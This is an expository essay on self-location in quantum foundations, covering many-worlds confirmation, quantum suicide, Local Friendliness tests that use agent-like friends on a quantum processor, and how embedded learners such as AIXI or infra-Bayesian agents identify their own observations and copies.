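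To restore the parallel, Wilson invents a theory in which God tosses a coin at every measurement to decide whether to create a second branch. After a measurement, an agent certain of this theory should think a second branch is twice as likely to exist as not. But the measurement gives the agent no reason to believe the theory.

Wilson's argument removes one reason for thinking that branching favours many worlds, but it doesn't refute someone who accepts the self-indication assumption as a general principle. He considers a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which Beauty's second waking depends on whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false, so no chance is involved, and he suspects that the answer is still ½. But if she bets at every waking and cares about her total winnings, she should still give double weight to the case with two wakings.

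### How results can confirm a theory in which every result occurs

Under the Born-weighted rule, no measurement result favours many worlds over the chance theory. Everettians still have to explain why laboratory results favour quantum mechanics over anything else. If every result occurs in some branch, it isn't obvious how any result could count for or against the theory.

Greaves and Myrvold (2008), in *Everett and evidence*, offer an account of confirmation that covers branching and non-branching theories without presupposing either. According to the summary in March's *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, the agent's "quasi-credence" in a result, given a theory, equals the chance the theory gives that result or, if the theory is a branching one, the total Born weight of the branches where the result occurs. After seeing a result, the agent discards everything that conflicts with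 it and rescales the rest.

Suppose the agent also considers a rival theory in which each result has a chance of ½. It measures ten qubits and sees nine 0s and a single 1. Under the quantum chance theory, the probability of that exact sequence is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. Many worlds assigns the sequence the same number, as a Born weight. Under the rival theory, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The result therefore raises the odds of each quantum theory against the rival by a factor of about 40, but leaves the odds between the two quantum theories unchanged.

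Greaves justifies this kind of rule by considering what an agent can plan before a measurement. The agent can decide how to revise its beliefs after each result, but it can't plan to react one way in a branch and another way in a single world, because the two would look the same to it. For many worlds, Greaves uses the Born weights to measure how much the agent cares about each successor, and argues that the usual reasons for updating by Bayes' rule still apply. But an agent that sees no reason to let Born weights guide its actions has no reason, on this argument, to let them guide its beliefs about theories.

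If many worlds is true, some versions of the agent will reach the wrong conclusion. One version sees five 0s followed by five 1s, which counts against many worlds by about 165 to 1. The versions that see five or more 1s have a combined weight of 0.16 per cent, the same as the probability of such a result under the chance theory. Dawid and Thébault (2014) object that the decision-theoretic argument for the Born rule gives these agents no basis for rejecting many worlds, however badly the data fit. March replies that the argument determines only what an agent should expect if many worlds is true. The agent's credence in many worlds can still fall, unless it was certain of the theory from the start.

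Adlam argues that if many worlds is true, an agent that sees 1 learns only which branch it is in, much as a duplicate who opens the door learns only which room it woke up in. According to the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, information purely about one's own location should never change one's beliefs about what the world as a whole is like. Adlam concludes that no result can confirm many worlds over any theory that allows the same result. Born weights already give this answer when many worlds is compared with the chance theory. But the thesis also rules out the factor of 40 over the rival, and without evidence of that kind an Everettian has no grounds for believing quantum mechanics at all.

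The principle is awkward for an agent that is still undecided between the chance theory and many worlds. Result 1 excludes every non-branching world with result 0, but it excludes no branching world. If the agent only crosses out the excluded worlds, the chance theory loses nine-tenths of its credence and many worlds loses none. This is the same ratio of 10 that came from "some copy sees this result". Greaves's rule avoids this, but it requires treating facts about location as evidence about theories.

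Adlam objects that any rule of this kind lets credence grow sharply as the number of copies increases. Born weights prevent this for branch copies but not for duplicates within a branch. Adlam also argues, in the later paper *Against Self-Location*, that no particular way of dividing belief among copies is compulsory. If that is right, the likelihood ratio between the theories isn't compulsory either.

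### Surviving ten rounds

Quantum suicide is a thought experiment that some physicists and philosophers think could give an agent better evidence. In each of ten rounds, a measurement with two equally weighted outcomes determines whether the agent dies instantly. The agent survives all ten. Under the chance theory, this had a probability of 1 in 1,024. Under many worlds, the agent survives in branches with a combined weight of 1/1,024 and is dead in the rest. These numbers are the same whatever rule of reasoning is used. The dispute is only about what a survivor, or a bystander who watched, should believe afterwards.

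| Rule | Ratio for the survivor | Ratio for the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| "Some copy sees this" | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| "I see this", by Born weight | 1 | 1 |
| Self-indication, each version equal | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Self-indication, by Born weight | 1 | 1 |
| Born weights rescaled among survivors, under many worlds only | 1,024 | 1 |

The survivor and the bystander agree in the first four rows. Where the ratio is 1,024, the agent's death can also be evidence for many worlds. A bystander who saw the agent die in the third round would favour many worlds by 8 to 1.

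Only the last row gives the survivor private evidence. The physicist Max Tegmark and others hold that, under many worlds, an agent can only find itself in a branch where it is alive. This amounts to rescaling the weight of the surviving branches to 1 while leaving the probability of survival under the chance theory at 1/1,024. But a survivor in a single world couldn't have found itself dead either. If we rescale there too, survival has probability 1 under both theories and is evidence for neither.

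The philosopher David Papineau, an Everettian, denies that survival confirms many worlds. He argues that the survivor learns that it is itself alive, not just that someone is, and that its own survival is no more probable under many worlds than under other interpretations. O'Brien (2025) replies in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* that this argument commits Everettians to two things many of them would rather avoid.

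An Everettian who accepts Papineau's argument should also give up a popular explanation of fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life needs the physical constants to have almost exactly their actual values. The explanation is that there are many universes with different constants, and observers can exist only in the hospitable ones. Roger White objected that other universes do nothing to make *this* universe hospitable, and Papineau's argument has the same form. O'Brien says that Papineau, Carroll and David Wallace have all indicated that they find such explanations viable.

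The other problem concerns personal identity. Derek Parfit held that there are no facts about identity beyond the physical and psychological ones. On his view, once the last round is over, "I" can only refer to the survivor, so "I am the survivor" is a tautology. That sentence would be informative if, as David Lewis held, there had been many distinct people all along who were exactly alike until their branches diverged. But Lewis's view requires hidden facts about identity that Everettians like Carroll reject.

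The argument from identity is weaker than it looks, because if "I am the survivor" is a tautology under many worlds, it is also a tautology for a survivor in a single world, and a tautology can't favour either theory. The evidence that favours many worlds is "there is a survivor". An agent that relies on this is again asking only whether some copy sees the result, though it does so only for measurements that could kill it.

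The comparison with fine-tuning is harder to answer. Papineau could say that the agent existed before the first round and can take its existence for granted, whereas nobody existed before the universe turned out to be hospitable. O'Brien responds that White's defenders take the universe's existence for granted in the same way, and that both assumptions depend on the disputed facts about identity. Everettians could also accept that the fine-tuning argument fails, as White does.

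Another reply is that an agent usually survives for a moment after the measurement, when doomed versions also exist and each version can wonder which one it is. O'Brien therefore restricts the case to instant deaths and uses the example of vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path without warning. But the evidence then depends on a tiny difference in timing. If death takes a second, Born weights apply as usual and survival favours neither theory, whereas if it takes no time, survival favours many worlds by 1,024 to 1, even though the survivor has exactly the same memories in both cases. The survivor and the bystander would also disagree after watching the same ten rounds, much like Freya and Wigner with their coin in Jones and Müller's experiment.

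O'Brien separately considers what the agent should expect *before* the first round. Papineau calls carrying the survivor's certainty back to that point "premature renormalisation". Carroll argues that the branches in which the agent dies are just as real and just as much part of its future. O'Brien answers that the agent can use the Born rule to predict what will happen, but not where its successors will find themselves, and that only branches with a living successor are relevant to the second question. O'Brien assumes there is a successor, so this answer can't reassure an agent that wants to have one in more than a thousandth of its future.

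O'Brien also imagines a society that has relied on a new kind of fusion reactor for more than twenty years. Its physicists then discover that, according to their best theory, the reactors should trigger vacuum decay within minutes. Some conclude that the theory is wrong, while others conclude that many worlds is true and that they live in one of the rare surviving branches. The second view eventually prevails. O'Brien suggests that people in this situation would find it easier to live expecting to survive than in constant terror, and counts this in favour of that expectation.

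The rules lead these people to very different conclusions. In the ten-round example, suppose the agent began with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the device was broken and harmless. A broken device makes survival certain, while a working one gives survival through all ten rounds a Born weight of 1/1,024. Judged by Born weight, the odds that the device is broken are about even after ten rounds and about a thousand to one after twenty. An agent that is sure of many worlds and asks only whether some copy survives would never suspect the device, since a surviving copy was certain either way. By Born weight, the physicists who doubt the theory are almost certainly right, and the reactors are probably safe.

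## What must a physical system do to count as an observer?

An agent must observe something before it can learn anything about its copies. The one-qubit model represented observation as a single controlled-NOT gate that wrote the qubit's value into a memory. If that is enough to count as an observation, then a stray photon that carries off a record has also observed something. Otherwise, a definition of an observer must specify what else an agent has to do.

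The answer matters most for experiments in which an outside controller undoes a friend's measurement, as in Deutsch's 1985 test. Such an experiment is informative about observers only if the friend was one. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026) point out in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* that it therefore always tests a claim about observations together with a sufficient condition for an observation to have happened. The experimenters need only a condition that people will accept as sufficient, not a full definition of an observer, though anyone who dislikes the result can still reject the condition.

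### A bound on what Alice and Bob can find

Most of these experiments test Local Friendliness, which combines two assumptions. The first, the absoluteness of observed events, is that a result someone observes is a single fact for everyone, rather than one that holds only relative to an observer or a branch. The second, local agency, is that a free choice is correlated only with events in its future light cone, the region that a signal from it could reach without traveling faster than light.

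The simplest test has one friend, Charlie, who works in a sealed laboratory that Alice controls. A source sends one qubit of an entangled pair to Charlie and the other to Bob, who is far away. Charlie measures his qubit and sees a result c, which is +1 or −1. Alice then chooses one of two settings:

- With x = 1, she opens the laboratory, asks Charlie what he saw, and takes his answer as her own result.
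- With x = 2, she reverses Charlie's measurement and then measures the qubit herself along another axis.

Bob measures his qubit along one of two axes. Write ⟨A₁B₂⟩ for the average product of Alice's and Bob's results when she uses her first setting and he uses his second, and so on. Local Friendliness implies that

S = −⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ − ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ − 2 ≤ 0.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Because observed events are absolute, c has a value in every run, including the runs in which Alice later erases it. By local agency, Alice's and Bob's choices don't affect how often c is +1. We can therefore sort the runs by c and prove the bound for each group. Take the runs with c = +1.
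2. In these runs Charlie always answers +1, so the first two terms add up to b₂ − b₁, where b₁ and b₂ are Bob's average results for his two settings. By local agency, these averages don't depend on what Alice chooses.
3. If two results of ±1 have averages p and q, their average product is at least |p + q| − 1, because the results add up to 0 whenever they differ. Let a₂ be Alice's average result after an undoing. The next two terms then add up to at most 2 − |a₂ + b₁| − |a₂ + b₂|, which is no more than 2 − |b₂ − b₁|.
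4. All four terms together therefore come to at most 2, so S is at most 0. The runs with c = −1 work the same way with the signs reversed.

Quantum theory predicts a violation. If the pair starts in (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, the average product is the cosine of the angle between the two axes. With Charlie's axis at 0°, Alice's second axis at 270°, and Bob's axes at 135° and 45°, ⟨A₁B₂⟩ is +0.707 and the other three averages are −0.707. This gives S = 2√2 − 2, or about 0.828, which is the maximum for any quantum state.

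John Bell's 1964 theorem gives the same bound for this arrangement, but its derivation needs a stronger assumption, for example that even measurements nobody makes have predetermined results. Many physicists respond to Bell by denying this, but that response doesn't work here because the proof uses only a result that Charlie actually saw. Del Santo and Gisin (2026) write in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* that with three or more settings on each side, the bounds differ, and Local Friendliness allows some correlations that Bell's assumptions forbid.

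The proof depends on Charlie being an observer. If he isn't, his outcome c need not exist in the runs where Alice undoes his measurement. The first step of the proof then fails, and the experiment amounts to an ordinary Bell test.

### Photons as friends

The first experiments used photons as the friends. In 2019 Massimiliano Proietti and colleagues tested an earlier inequality of Brukner's with single-qubit friends, and physicists realized only later that the results also violated Local Friendliness. In 2020 Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues, who proved the Local Friendliness theorem, published their own violation, using the path of a single photon as the friend.

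Some physicists accept even a photon as an observer. On Rovelli's relational view, any system that gains information about another in a suitable interaction has observed it. By that standard, experiments have already ruled out Local Friendliness, apart from the usual loopholes. But Bong and colleagues conceded that a photon's path isn't the sentient observer Wigner had in mind, and Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, expect most physicists and philosophers to remain unconvinced. There is also a physical reason for doubt, because a lone qubit is an ambiguous record and nothing about the photon determines which quantity it measured.

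### A friend with thoughts

Wiseman and colleagues look for a friend that almost nobody could dismiss. They propose a program with human-level intelligence that runs on a quantum computer, so that Alice can talk to it in some runs and reverse it in others. They speak of "thoughts" instead of consciousness, hoping to avoid arguments about what consciousness is. Their version of the theorem replaces the absoluteness of observed events with three assumptions about thoughts and adds two about technology. They also match each assumption to an approach to quantum theory that rejects it:

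| Assumption | What it asserts | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Local agency | A free choice is correlated only with events in its future light cone | Bohmian mechanics |
| Physical supervenience | Every thought depends on a physical process in a bounded region of space and time | A version of many worlds in which each person has a single mind that follows one branch |
| Ego absolutism | My communicable thoughts are real, and not only relative to something | Everett, the relational view, QBism |
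| Friendliness | Anyone who shows at least my cognitive ability in open conversation has thoughts as real as mine | Spontaneous-collapse theories |
| Human-level AI | People can build it | Roger Penrose, who thinks human understanding goes beyond computation |
| Universal quantum computing | People can build machines large and fast enough to run it | The view that thinking causes collapse |

The six assumptions can't all be true. They don't include the claim that quantum theory holds for everything, and Alice doesn't need to know the friend's quantum state. Wiseman and colleagues conclude that physicists can no longer say that quantum theory "needs no interpretation", because holding that view doesn't involve rejecting any of the six.

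Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, finds a gap in the proof. Suppose that between Charlie's measurement and Alice's there are two absolutely real Charlies in the laboratory, one who saw +1 and one who saw −1, and that afterwards there is only one again. Each can truthfully say that his thoughts are real, so the assumptions hold. But there is no longer a single c for Alice's result to match, so the second step of the proof fails. The only remaining restriction is that Alice and Bob can't signal to each other, and quantum correlations obey it.

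This could happen even in a theory with one world. Some collapse theories describe matter by how its mass is spread through space, and they might allow two Charlies, each with half the normal density, to exist for a while. Since people with half the density would process information in the same way, Kent finds it plausible that both would be conscious. To rule this out, Kent suggests a further postulate, that a conscious observer has at most one successor at any later time. This postulate matters to an agent that wonders about its future copies because it would rule them out. If the full experiment violated the bound, the friend might have temporarily become two, but the result alone couldn't distinguish this from the failure of another assumption.

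Kent also doubts that the word "thoughts" avoids the problem of consciousness. People have unconscious thoughts that others can infer from their behaviour, and these are no more certainly real than any other brain process. Wiseman and colleagues defend ego absolutism by appealing to Descartes, who was surer of his own thoughts than of anything else, but that certainty applies only to conscious thoughts. But if we restrict the assumptions to conscious thoughts, an intelligent conversation no longer proves that the friend qualifies, because the friend could be as clever as Alice without being conscious.

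The friend that Wiseman and colleagues propose would need about 10¹⁹ error-corrected qubits and a sequence of about 10¹⁴ operations. Artificial intelligence has advanced much faster than quantum computing since their proposal, so the main obstacle is now the quantum computer. Del Santo and Gisin regard the experiment as science fiction for the foreseeable future.

### Making the friend larger

Until then, experimenters can try friends that come closer to being observers, but they need to agree on how to measure closeness. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (Zeng, Labib and Russo, 2024) lists mass, complexity, irreversibility, consciousness and agency among the possible measures. The paper uses the branch factor, which builds on Taylor and McCulloch's definition of a branch. The branch factor is the number of gates needed to make the friend's two memory states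 interfere minus the number needed to tell them apart, with each two-qubit gate counted twice.

Suppose the friend is a row of n qubits that are all 0 after one result and all 1 after the other. Making the two states interfere involves all n qubits, but telling them apart involves only one, so the branch factor is n − 1. A single photon has a branch factor of 0. Zeng and colleagues report violations for branch factors up to 16, which corresponds to 17 qubits. If noise shrinks all the correlations equally, there is still a violation as long as they are at least 71 per cent of their ideal size. Larger friends need more gates, so a friend ten times larger needs gates with about a tenth of the error rate.

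The branch factor measures how firmly two branches have separated. An observer's branches should separate firmly, but a system can easily score high without observing anything in the usual sense. For example, a friend made of ten qubits could be all 0 after one result and in a randomly chosen quantum state after the other. By a formula that Zeng and colleagues quote, its branch factor is almost certainly above 100,000, although its second "memory" is noise. The row of 17 qubits is a better record, but it only repeats one bit 17 times.

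Zeng and colleagues suggest that if violations stopped at some branch factor, this might show where a system becomes an observer and collapse sets in. It would be hard to be sure, because the effects that Wigner looks for can also weaken without collapse. In simulations by Rivlin, Engineer and Baumann (2025), in *Emergence of Classicality in Wigner's Friend Scenarios*, the laboratory contains an environment that causes decoherence, and the friend is a group of qubits within it. The effects become weaker as the friend gets larger, even though the whole laboratory evolves unitarily.

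### Four agents on a quantum chip

Laux and Cavalcanti try to make the friend do more instead of making it bigger. They borrow a definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. Their sufficient condition is that the friend gains information about another system and uses that information to determine what it does next. They built four small friends as reversible circuits and ran them on IBM's ibm_marrakesh processor.

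The reflex agent is about as sophisticated as a thermostat. It records Charlie's result in a memory qubit and switches on a second qubit if the result was 1.

The guessing agent records its first result and writes the same value in a register as its prediction for a second measurement. Between the measurements, the circuit rotates the measured qubit so that, by the Born rule, the second result should match the first 75 per cent of the time. On the hardware, the prediction was right 71.5 per cent of the time.

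The betting agent has money. It starts with ¾ of a unit, of which ¼ is already on the table and ½ is in a wallet made of two qubits. The bet pays 1 if the second measurement gives 1. After a first result of 0, this has a probability of ¼, and after a first result of 1 it has a probability of ¾. The rules require a stake at least as large as the probability of winning, so the best policy is to stake exactly that much:

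- If the first result is 0, the agent leaves the stake at ¼ and keeps ½. It ends with 1½ a quarter of the time and with ½ otherwise, which averages ¾.
- If the first result is 1, the agent adds the contents of its wallet to the stake. It ends with 1 three-quarters of the time and with nothing otherwise, which also averages ¾.

The agent thus breaks even. The fixed-stake agent plays the same game but stakes ¾ whatever it saw first. It wins half the time, so it loses ¼ of a unit per game on average. On the hardware, the betting agent lost an average of 0.03 and the fixed-stake agent 0.27 when Laux and Cavalcanti calculated the payouts from the agents' own records of the second result.

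In the runs with x = 1, Alice reads the memory of the first result. In the runs with x = 2, she reverses everything the agent did, including the second measurement, the bet and the payout. The wallet then holds ½ again and the memories are blank. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof that an agent in this position can't even know that someone has reversed it, because otherwise Alice could use that knowledge to send signals faster than light.

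All four agents violated the bound. Each value below is the average of ten sets of 10,000 runs:

| Agent | What it does with its first result | S with simulated noise | S on the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Switches a device on or off | 0.679 | 0.465 ± 0.009 |
| Guessing | Predicts a second result | 0.666 | 0.435 ± 0.013 |
| Fixed-stake | Records it, but always bets ¾ | 0.676 | 0.378 ± 0.019 |
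| Betting | Chooses how much to bet | 0.663 | 0.306 ± 0.012 |

Without noise, every agent would reach 0.828. The processor kept about 87 per cent of the ideal correlations for the reflex agent and 82 per cent for the betting agent. The numbers don't support the idea that agency itself shrinks the violation. The fixed-stake agent ignores what it saw and still scored lower than the guessing agent, which uses it. More elaborate agents also need more gates. Running and reversing the reflex agent takes five two-qubit gates, including the one that prepares the entangled pair, while the betting agent takes nine. Laux and Cavalcanti note that ordinary hardware errors can explain the whole decline, though their data can't exclude a further effect.

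Alice may also misread Charlie's memory. If this happens with probability ε, the bound rises from 0 to 4ε. ε was about 0.02 for each agent in separate calibration runs, so the bound is less than 0.1, well below all four results.

Other loopholes are still open. Alice and Bob are parts of one chip, but they should be far enough apart that no signal can pass between them during a run, which means about 1.8 kilometres for the longest circuit. The settings came from two more qubits on the same chip, so something on the chip could have influenced both the settings and the results. A better experiment would take its settings from an outside source of random numbers and link a quantum computer for Alice to a distant measuring device for Bob, which needn't be a computer.

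The largest loophole is still whether the friend counts as an observer. The experimenters worked out the betting policy in advance and built it into the gates, so the circuit never calculates a probability. The same kind of gate records the result and places the bet, and only the designers' description makes one qubit a memory and another a wallet. Except for the fixed-stake agent, the agents do meet the stated condition, because the result they record determines how they bet. But they understand no more than a photon does, so anyone who thinks an observer must understand something wouldn't count them as observers.

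### When a friend may trust "I saw tails"

In 2018 Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner published a thought experiment in which friends who use quantum theory to reason about one another reach a contradiction. This problem doesn't arise when the friend is a photon, which can't reason. Cavalcanti and Wiseman (2021) note in *Implications of Local Friendliness violation for quantum causality* that Frauchiger and Renner's argument, unlike the Local Friendliness theorem, assumes parts of quantum theory.

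Steane (2026), in *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation*, gives a compact version. A friend in one laboratory looks at a quantum coin that shows heads with probability ⅓ and tails with probability ⅔. After heads, this friend prepares a spin pointing down, and after tails, a spin in an equal superposition of up and down. A friend in a second laboratory then measures the spin. The state of the two laboratories is

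(|heads⟩|down⟩ + |tails⟩|down⟩ + |tails⟩|up⟩)/√3.

Each laboratory has an outside controller, who tests whether its two memory states are superposed with a plus sign or a minus sign between them. Suppose the coin laboratory's controller finds "minus" and reasons as follows:

1. In the part of the state with spin down, heads and tails have a plus sign between them, so that part can't give "minus". The spin friend must have seen up.
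2. The spin can be up only after tails, so the coin friend must have seen tails.
3. A coin friend who saw tails knows that the spin was in an equal superposition of up and down, and is therefore certain that the test of the spin laboratory will give "plus".

So whenever one controller finds "minus", the other should find "plus". But the amplitude for two minuses is −1/(2√3), so both controllers find "minus" in one run out of twelve.

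Steane locates the mistake in what the coin friend infers from "I saw tails". If the laboratory evolves unitarily and a controller is going to test it as a whole, the heads term remains and can affect the results. The friend should therefore make predictions from the full state, which doesn't guarantee "plus". If tails leaves a permanent record, the friend may drop the heads term and correctly predict "plus". The contradiction disappears in this case too, because the record destroys the interference that let the controller infer "up" from "minus". Two minuses still occur in one run out of twelve, but only after heads.

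A friend who may be undone can therefore use its observation to predict only events that happen while the record lasts. The betting agent does this when it bets on its second measurement, because it still remembers the first result. It couldn't use that memory to predict what Alice will find after she erases it.

For Steane, permanent records also let us say that a measurement had one result, in one world, without changing Schrödinger's equation. This suggests a strict requirement that an observer leave a trace that lasts forever. People do this easily. Steane calculates that if a four-kilogram cat were in two places ten centimetres apart for one second, a change in gravity of about 10⁻³³ metres per second squared would reverse the sign between the two terms of the superposition.

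If only permanent records count, no experiment can refute Local Friendliness, because any friend that Alice can undo is not an observer. This view is consistent, but it has an odd consequence for Laux and Cavalcanti's agents. The settings are chosen after the agent has placed its bet, so whether the agent observed anything would depend on what Alice did later, even though nothing in the agent was different at the time. Steane accepts this dependence on the future and compares it to the horizon of a black hole, whose exact position depends on what later falls in.

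A talking friend wouldn't resolve the disagreement either. Steane points out that programmers could program a quantum computer to reason from the tails term alone or from the full state. Its announcement would then reflect that choice.

### Can a coherent friend deliberate?

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) require more of an agent than Russell and Norvig do. Their agent must build a model of its world, use the model to compare possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one. They argue that a purely quantum system can't do this in purely quantum surroundings, where everything evolves unitarily without decoherence.

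An agent builds a model by copying information from its environment, and it compares two actions by trying each on a separate copy of the model. But nothing can copy an unknown quantum state. Because quantum evolution is linear, a machine that correctly copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩. Two real copies would be (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩), which is a different state unless α or β is 0. The agent could move the unknown state into its memory instead, but then the state would no longer be in the environment, and a model of it would be of little use.

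Suppose the environment supplies plenty of identical copies of a qubit. The agent wants to turn the qubit into |0⟩ and tries two actions on separate copies. The first action would succeed with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, so the agent should always choose the first. But by linearity, a circuit that picks whichever action succeeded acts on each term of the superposition separately. The terms in which only the first action succeeded have a total weight of 0.64, and those in which only the second succeeded have a total weight of 0.04. In the remaining 0.32, both trials have the same result, so they don't favor either action. The agent chooses different actions in different terms and ends up entangled with the qubit it was trying to control.

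This last difficulty seems less serious than the ban on copying. The agent's choice would never be perfectly reliable, but people's choices aren't either. If the agent tried each action on 20 copies and chose the one that succeeded more often, the terms in which the better action didn't clearly win would have a total weight below one in 10,000.

Despite the ban on copying, a machine can copy a state perfectly if the state belongs to a known set of distinguishable states, such as |0⟩ and |1⟩. Decoherence provides such a set in everyday life, so Adlam and colleagues exempt ordinary agents in an Everettian universe. On a quantum computer, the designers provide the set. The betting agent can copy its first result into its wallet because the result is 0 in one term and 1 in the other, and the same gate copies both correctly.

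A human-level program could deliberate inside Alice's laboratory in the same way. Within each term it would be an ordinary program working with ordinary bits, and it could copy its world model any number of times. Adlam and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out the experiment that Wiseman and colleagues propose, but it limits what the friend could think about. The friend could reason about the results it had recorded, but it couldn't take in an unknown quantum state and compare what different actions would do to it. Every copy it made while deliberating would be another record of its result, and Alice would have to reverse them all.

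## How can an agent inside its own model define an observation and count its copies?

The designers of the betting agent on IBM's chip decided in advance which of its qubits was a memory, so the agent never had to work out what it had observed. An embedded agent that models the whole world as physics is not given this information. Its model contains fields and particles, and the agent is some pattern among them. The agent has to find that pattern, decide which physical events count as its observations, and decide what to do if the pattern occurs more than once.

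### A channel that comes for free

AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, doesn't have this problem, because its observations, called percepts, are defined as whatever arrives through a fixed channel. Its hypotheses are programs that take in actions and return percepts. A program of ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), and AIXI drops any program that predicts a percept that doesn't arrive.

The laws of physics describe particles and don't output percepts, so they aren't a hypothesis of this kind. AIXI has to add a bridge hypothesis, a rule that picks out one place in the physical world and translates its state into percepts. For example, the rule might read the charges on the pixels of a particular camera in a particular order. The full hypothesis is as long as the physics and the bridge together.

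*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) argues that practical learners can do much worse than an ideal learner at finding the right bridge. If the bridge takes a thousand bits to describe, an ideal learner makes at most about a thousand bits' worth of extra mistakes. But an agent that has to guess an n-bit password, and is told only whether each guess was right, needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, or about a million for twenty bits.

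In an interview with Filan (2022) for the AXRP podcast, Vanessa Kosoy gives the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. A physicist would never suppose that the fine-structure constant changes whenever this camera goes dark. But "all my percepts are black" is a very short condition in AIXI's language, so a program in which physics changes at that moment is only slightly longer than one in which it doesn't. AIXI therefore assigns far too much probability to such a change.

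The bridge becomes ambiguous when the physical model contains copies of the agent. Suppose two identical computers are running the agent's program, and one is about to see a red wall and the other a green one. A bridge to either computer fits everything the agent has seen so far. The physics fully describes both computers but does not determine which wall "I" will see.

Because the agent is part of its own model, its actions can also be evidence about which universe it is in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that update on their own actions as well as their percepts. If an agent would turn left with probability 0.9 in one universe and 0.3 in another, turning left favours the first universe by three to one. AIXI would learn nothing from the turn, because its hypotheses predict only percepts. If a universe contains a duplicate running the same program, the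 agent's action is also evidence about what the duplicate does.

### Charging for the address

One solution is to accept that every hypothesis needs a bridge and charge for it by length. Hutter has proposed judging a theory of everything by the combined length of two programs, one that generates the world and one that finds the observer's experiences in it. A similar proposal, known as UDASSA, uses description lengths to weigh observers' experiences. As a formula, the weight of a world u together with a location s is

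w(u, s) = 2^(−(ℓ(u) + ℓ(s))),

where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for each.

The location term prevents a theory from scoring well just by generating everything. A very short program can print every possible string of bits, and its output contains every agent's experiences somewhere. But specifying where a particular 10,000-bit record appears in that output takes about 10,000 bits, so the theory does no better than writing out the record. A physical theory of 2,000 bits with a 500-bit location totals 2,500 bits, which is a much better score.

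Picking out one of a million similar duplicates takes about 20 extra bits, so each gets about a millionth of the weight that a single agent would have. Together they weigh about as much as that single agent, so a theory gains almost nothing by containing more duplicates. The weights aren't exactly equal, because some copies have shorter descriptions. "The copy in the first room" is shorter than "the copy in room 618,203", so the first copy gets more weight.

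This also works when there are infinitely many copies. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) describes an endless series in which each copy differs only slightly from the one before, and raises the question of what equal treatment could mean there. No probability distribution can give infinitely many copies the same positive weight, but description lengths can still give every copy some weight. In one standard code for whole numbers, copy 1 takes one bit and gets weight ½, copies 2 and 3 take three bits each and get weight ⅛ each, and copies 4 to 7 take five bits each and get weight 1/32 each. The weights of the whole series add up to 1.

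Jones and Müller discuss a related rule that uses only the agent's state, not the world's. If x is a string that describes Freya now and y describes what she might observe next, she assigns y the algorithmic probability M(y|x), which is large when y is highly compressible given x. For instance, if x is a long string of 1s, M gives a probability close to 1 that the next few symbols are also 1s. Freya doesn't need a list of her copies to use this rule, and the rule doesn't specify whether any physical computer is running them.

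The choice of programming language affects these answers. Switching languages can change every length by up to some constant, and a 10-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Jones and Müller also mention this dependence and note that the probabilities M gives don't add up to 1.

Description length doesn't single out the Born rule either. A program that gives each branch a code of −log₂(Born weight) bits reproduces Born weights, but one that gives every branch a code of the same length is about as short. An agent could instead learn to use Born weights from its data. For 900 qubits with Born weights of ⅓ and ⅔, a typical laboratory record takes about 826 bits in the Born code and 900 in the equal-length code, which favours the Born code by a factor of about 10²².

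### Looking for the program instead of the place

Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, drops the bridge from the hypothesis. The agent starts with a description of the universe from no particular point of view. It knows its own source code and searches the described universe for places where that code is running. The agent should expect to see the inputs the code receives there. If the code isn't running anywhere, the agent can more or less ignore that universe.

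The hard part is saying when a physical system runs a program, since systems as physically different as a laptop and an abacus can both add. Kosoy and Appel propose that the world runs a program if the world's state depends on what the program outputs.

Ordinary probability can't express this. An agent certain that 2 + 2 is 4 can't ask what the world would be like if the answer were 5, so it would have to say that every universe is computing 2 + 2. The agent also needs to be uncertain about its own program so that it can consider what would happen if it acted differently. Kosoy and Appel therefore use Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty without probabilities. An infra-Bayesian belief is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set.

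For example, an agent may know a rule for the even-numbered bits of a sequence and have no idea about the odd ones. Its set contains every distribution that obeys the rule, whatever the odd bits do. A single distribution in which the odd bits are fair coin tosses would be a much stronger claim, and if it were wrong, it could even prevent the agent from learning the rule for the even bits. (The formal definition also allows distributions whose total is less than 1.)

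### The bridge transform

The calculation that turns such a belief into an answer about running programs is the bridge transform. It uses three things:

- γ, a computational world, which assigns an output to every program under consideration.
- φ, a physical state of the universe.
- α, a set of computational worlds that are all compatible with φ. It must contain γ.

The original belief covers pairs (γ, φ). The transform adds α, a set of computational worlds. For a single case, the original belief must allow each world in α together with φ. If all the worlds in α agree on a program's output, the universe is running that program.

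Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and a screen displays the result. The belief allows only "output 0, screen 0" and "output 1, screen 1". When the screen shows 0, α can't include the world in which the output is 1, so the universe is running the program. If the screen is broken and always blank, the belief allows both outputs with a blank screen. Then α can contain both worlds, so the universe may not be running the program.

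The set α could also contain only the actual world, since a hidden machine elsewhere might be running the program. So the transform can guarantee that a program runs, but never that it doesn't.

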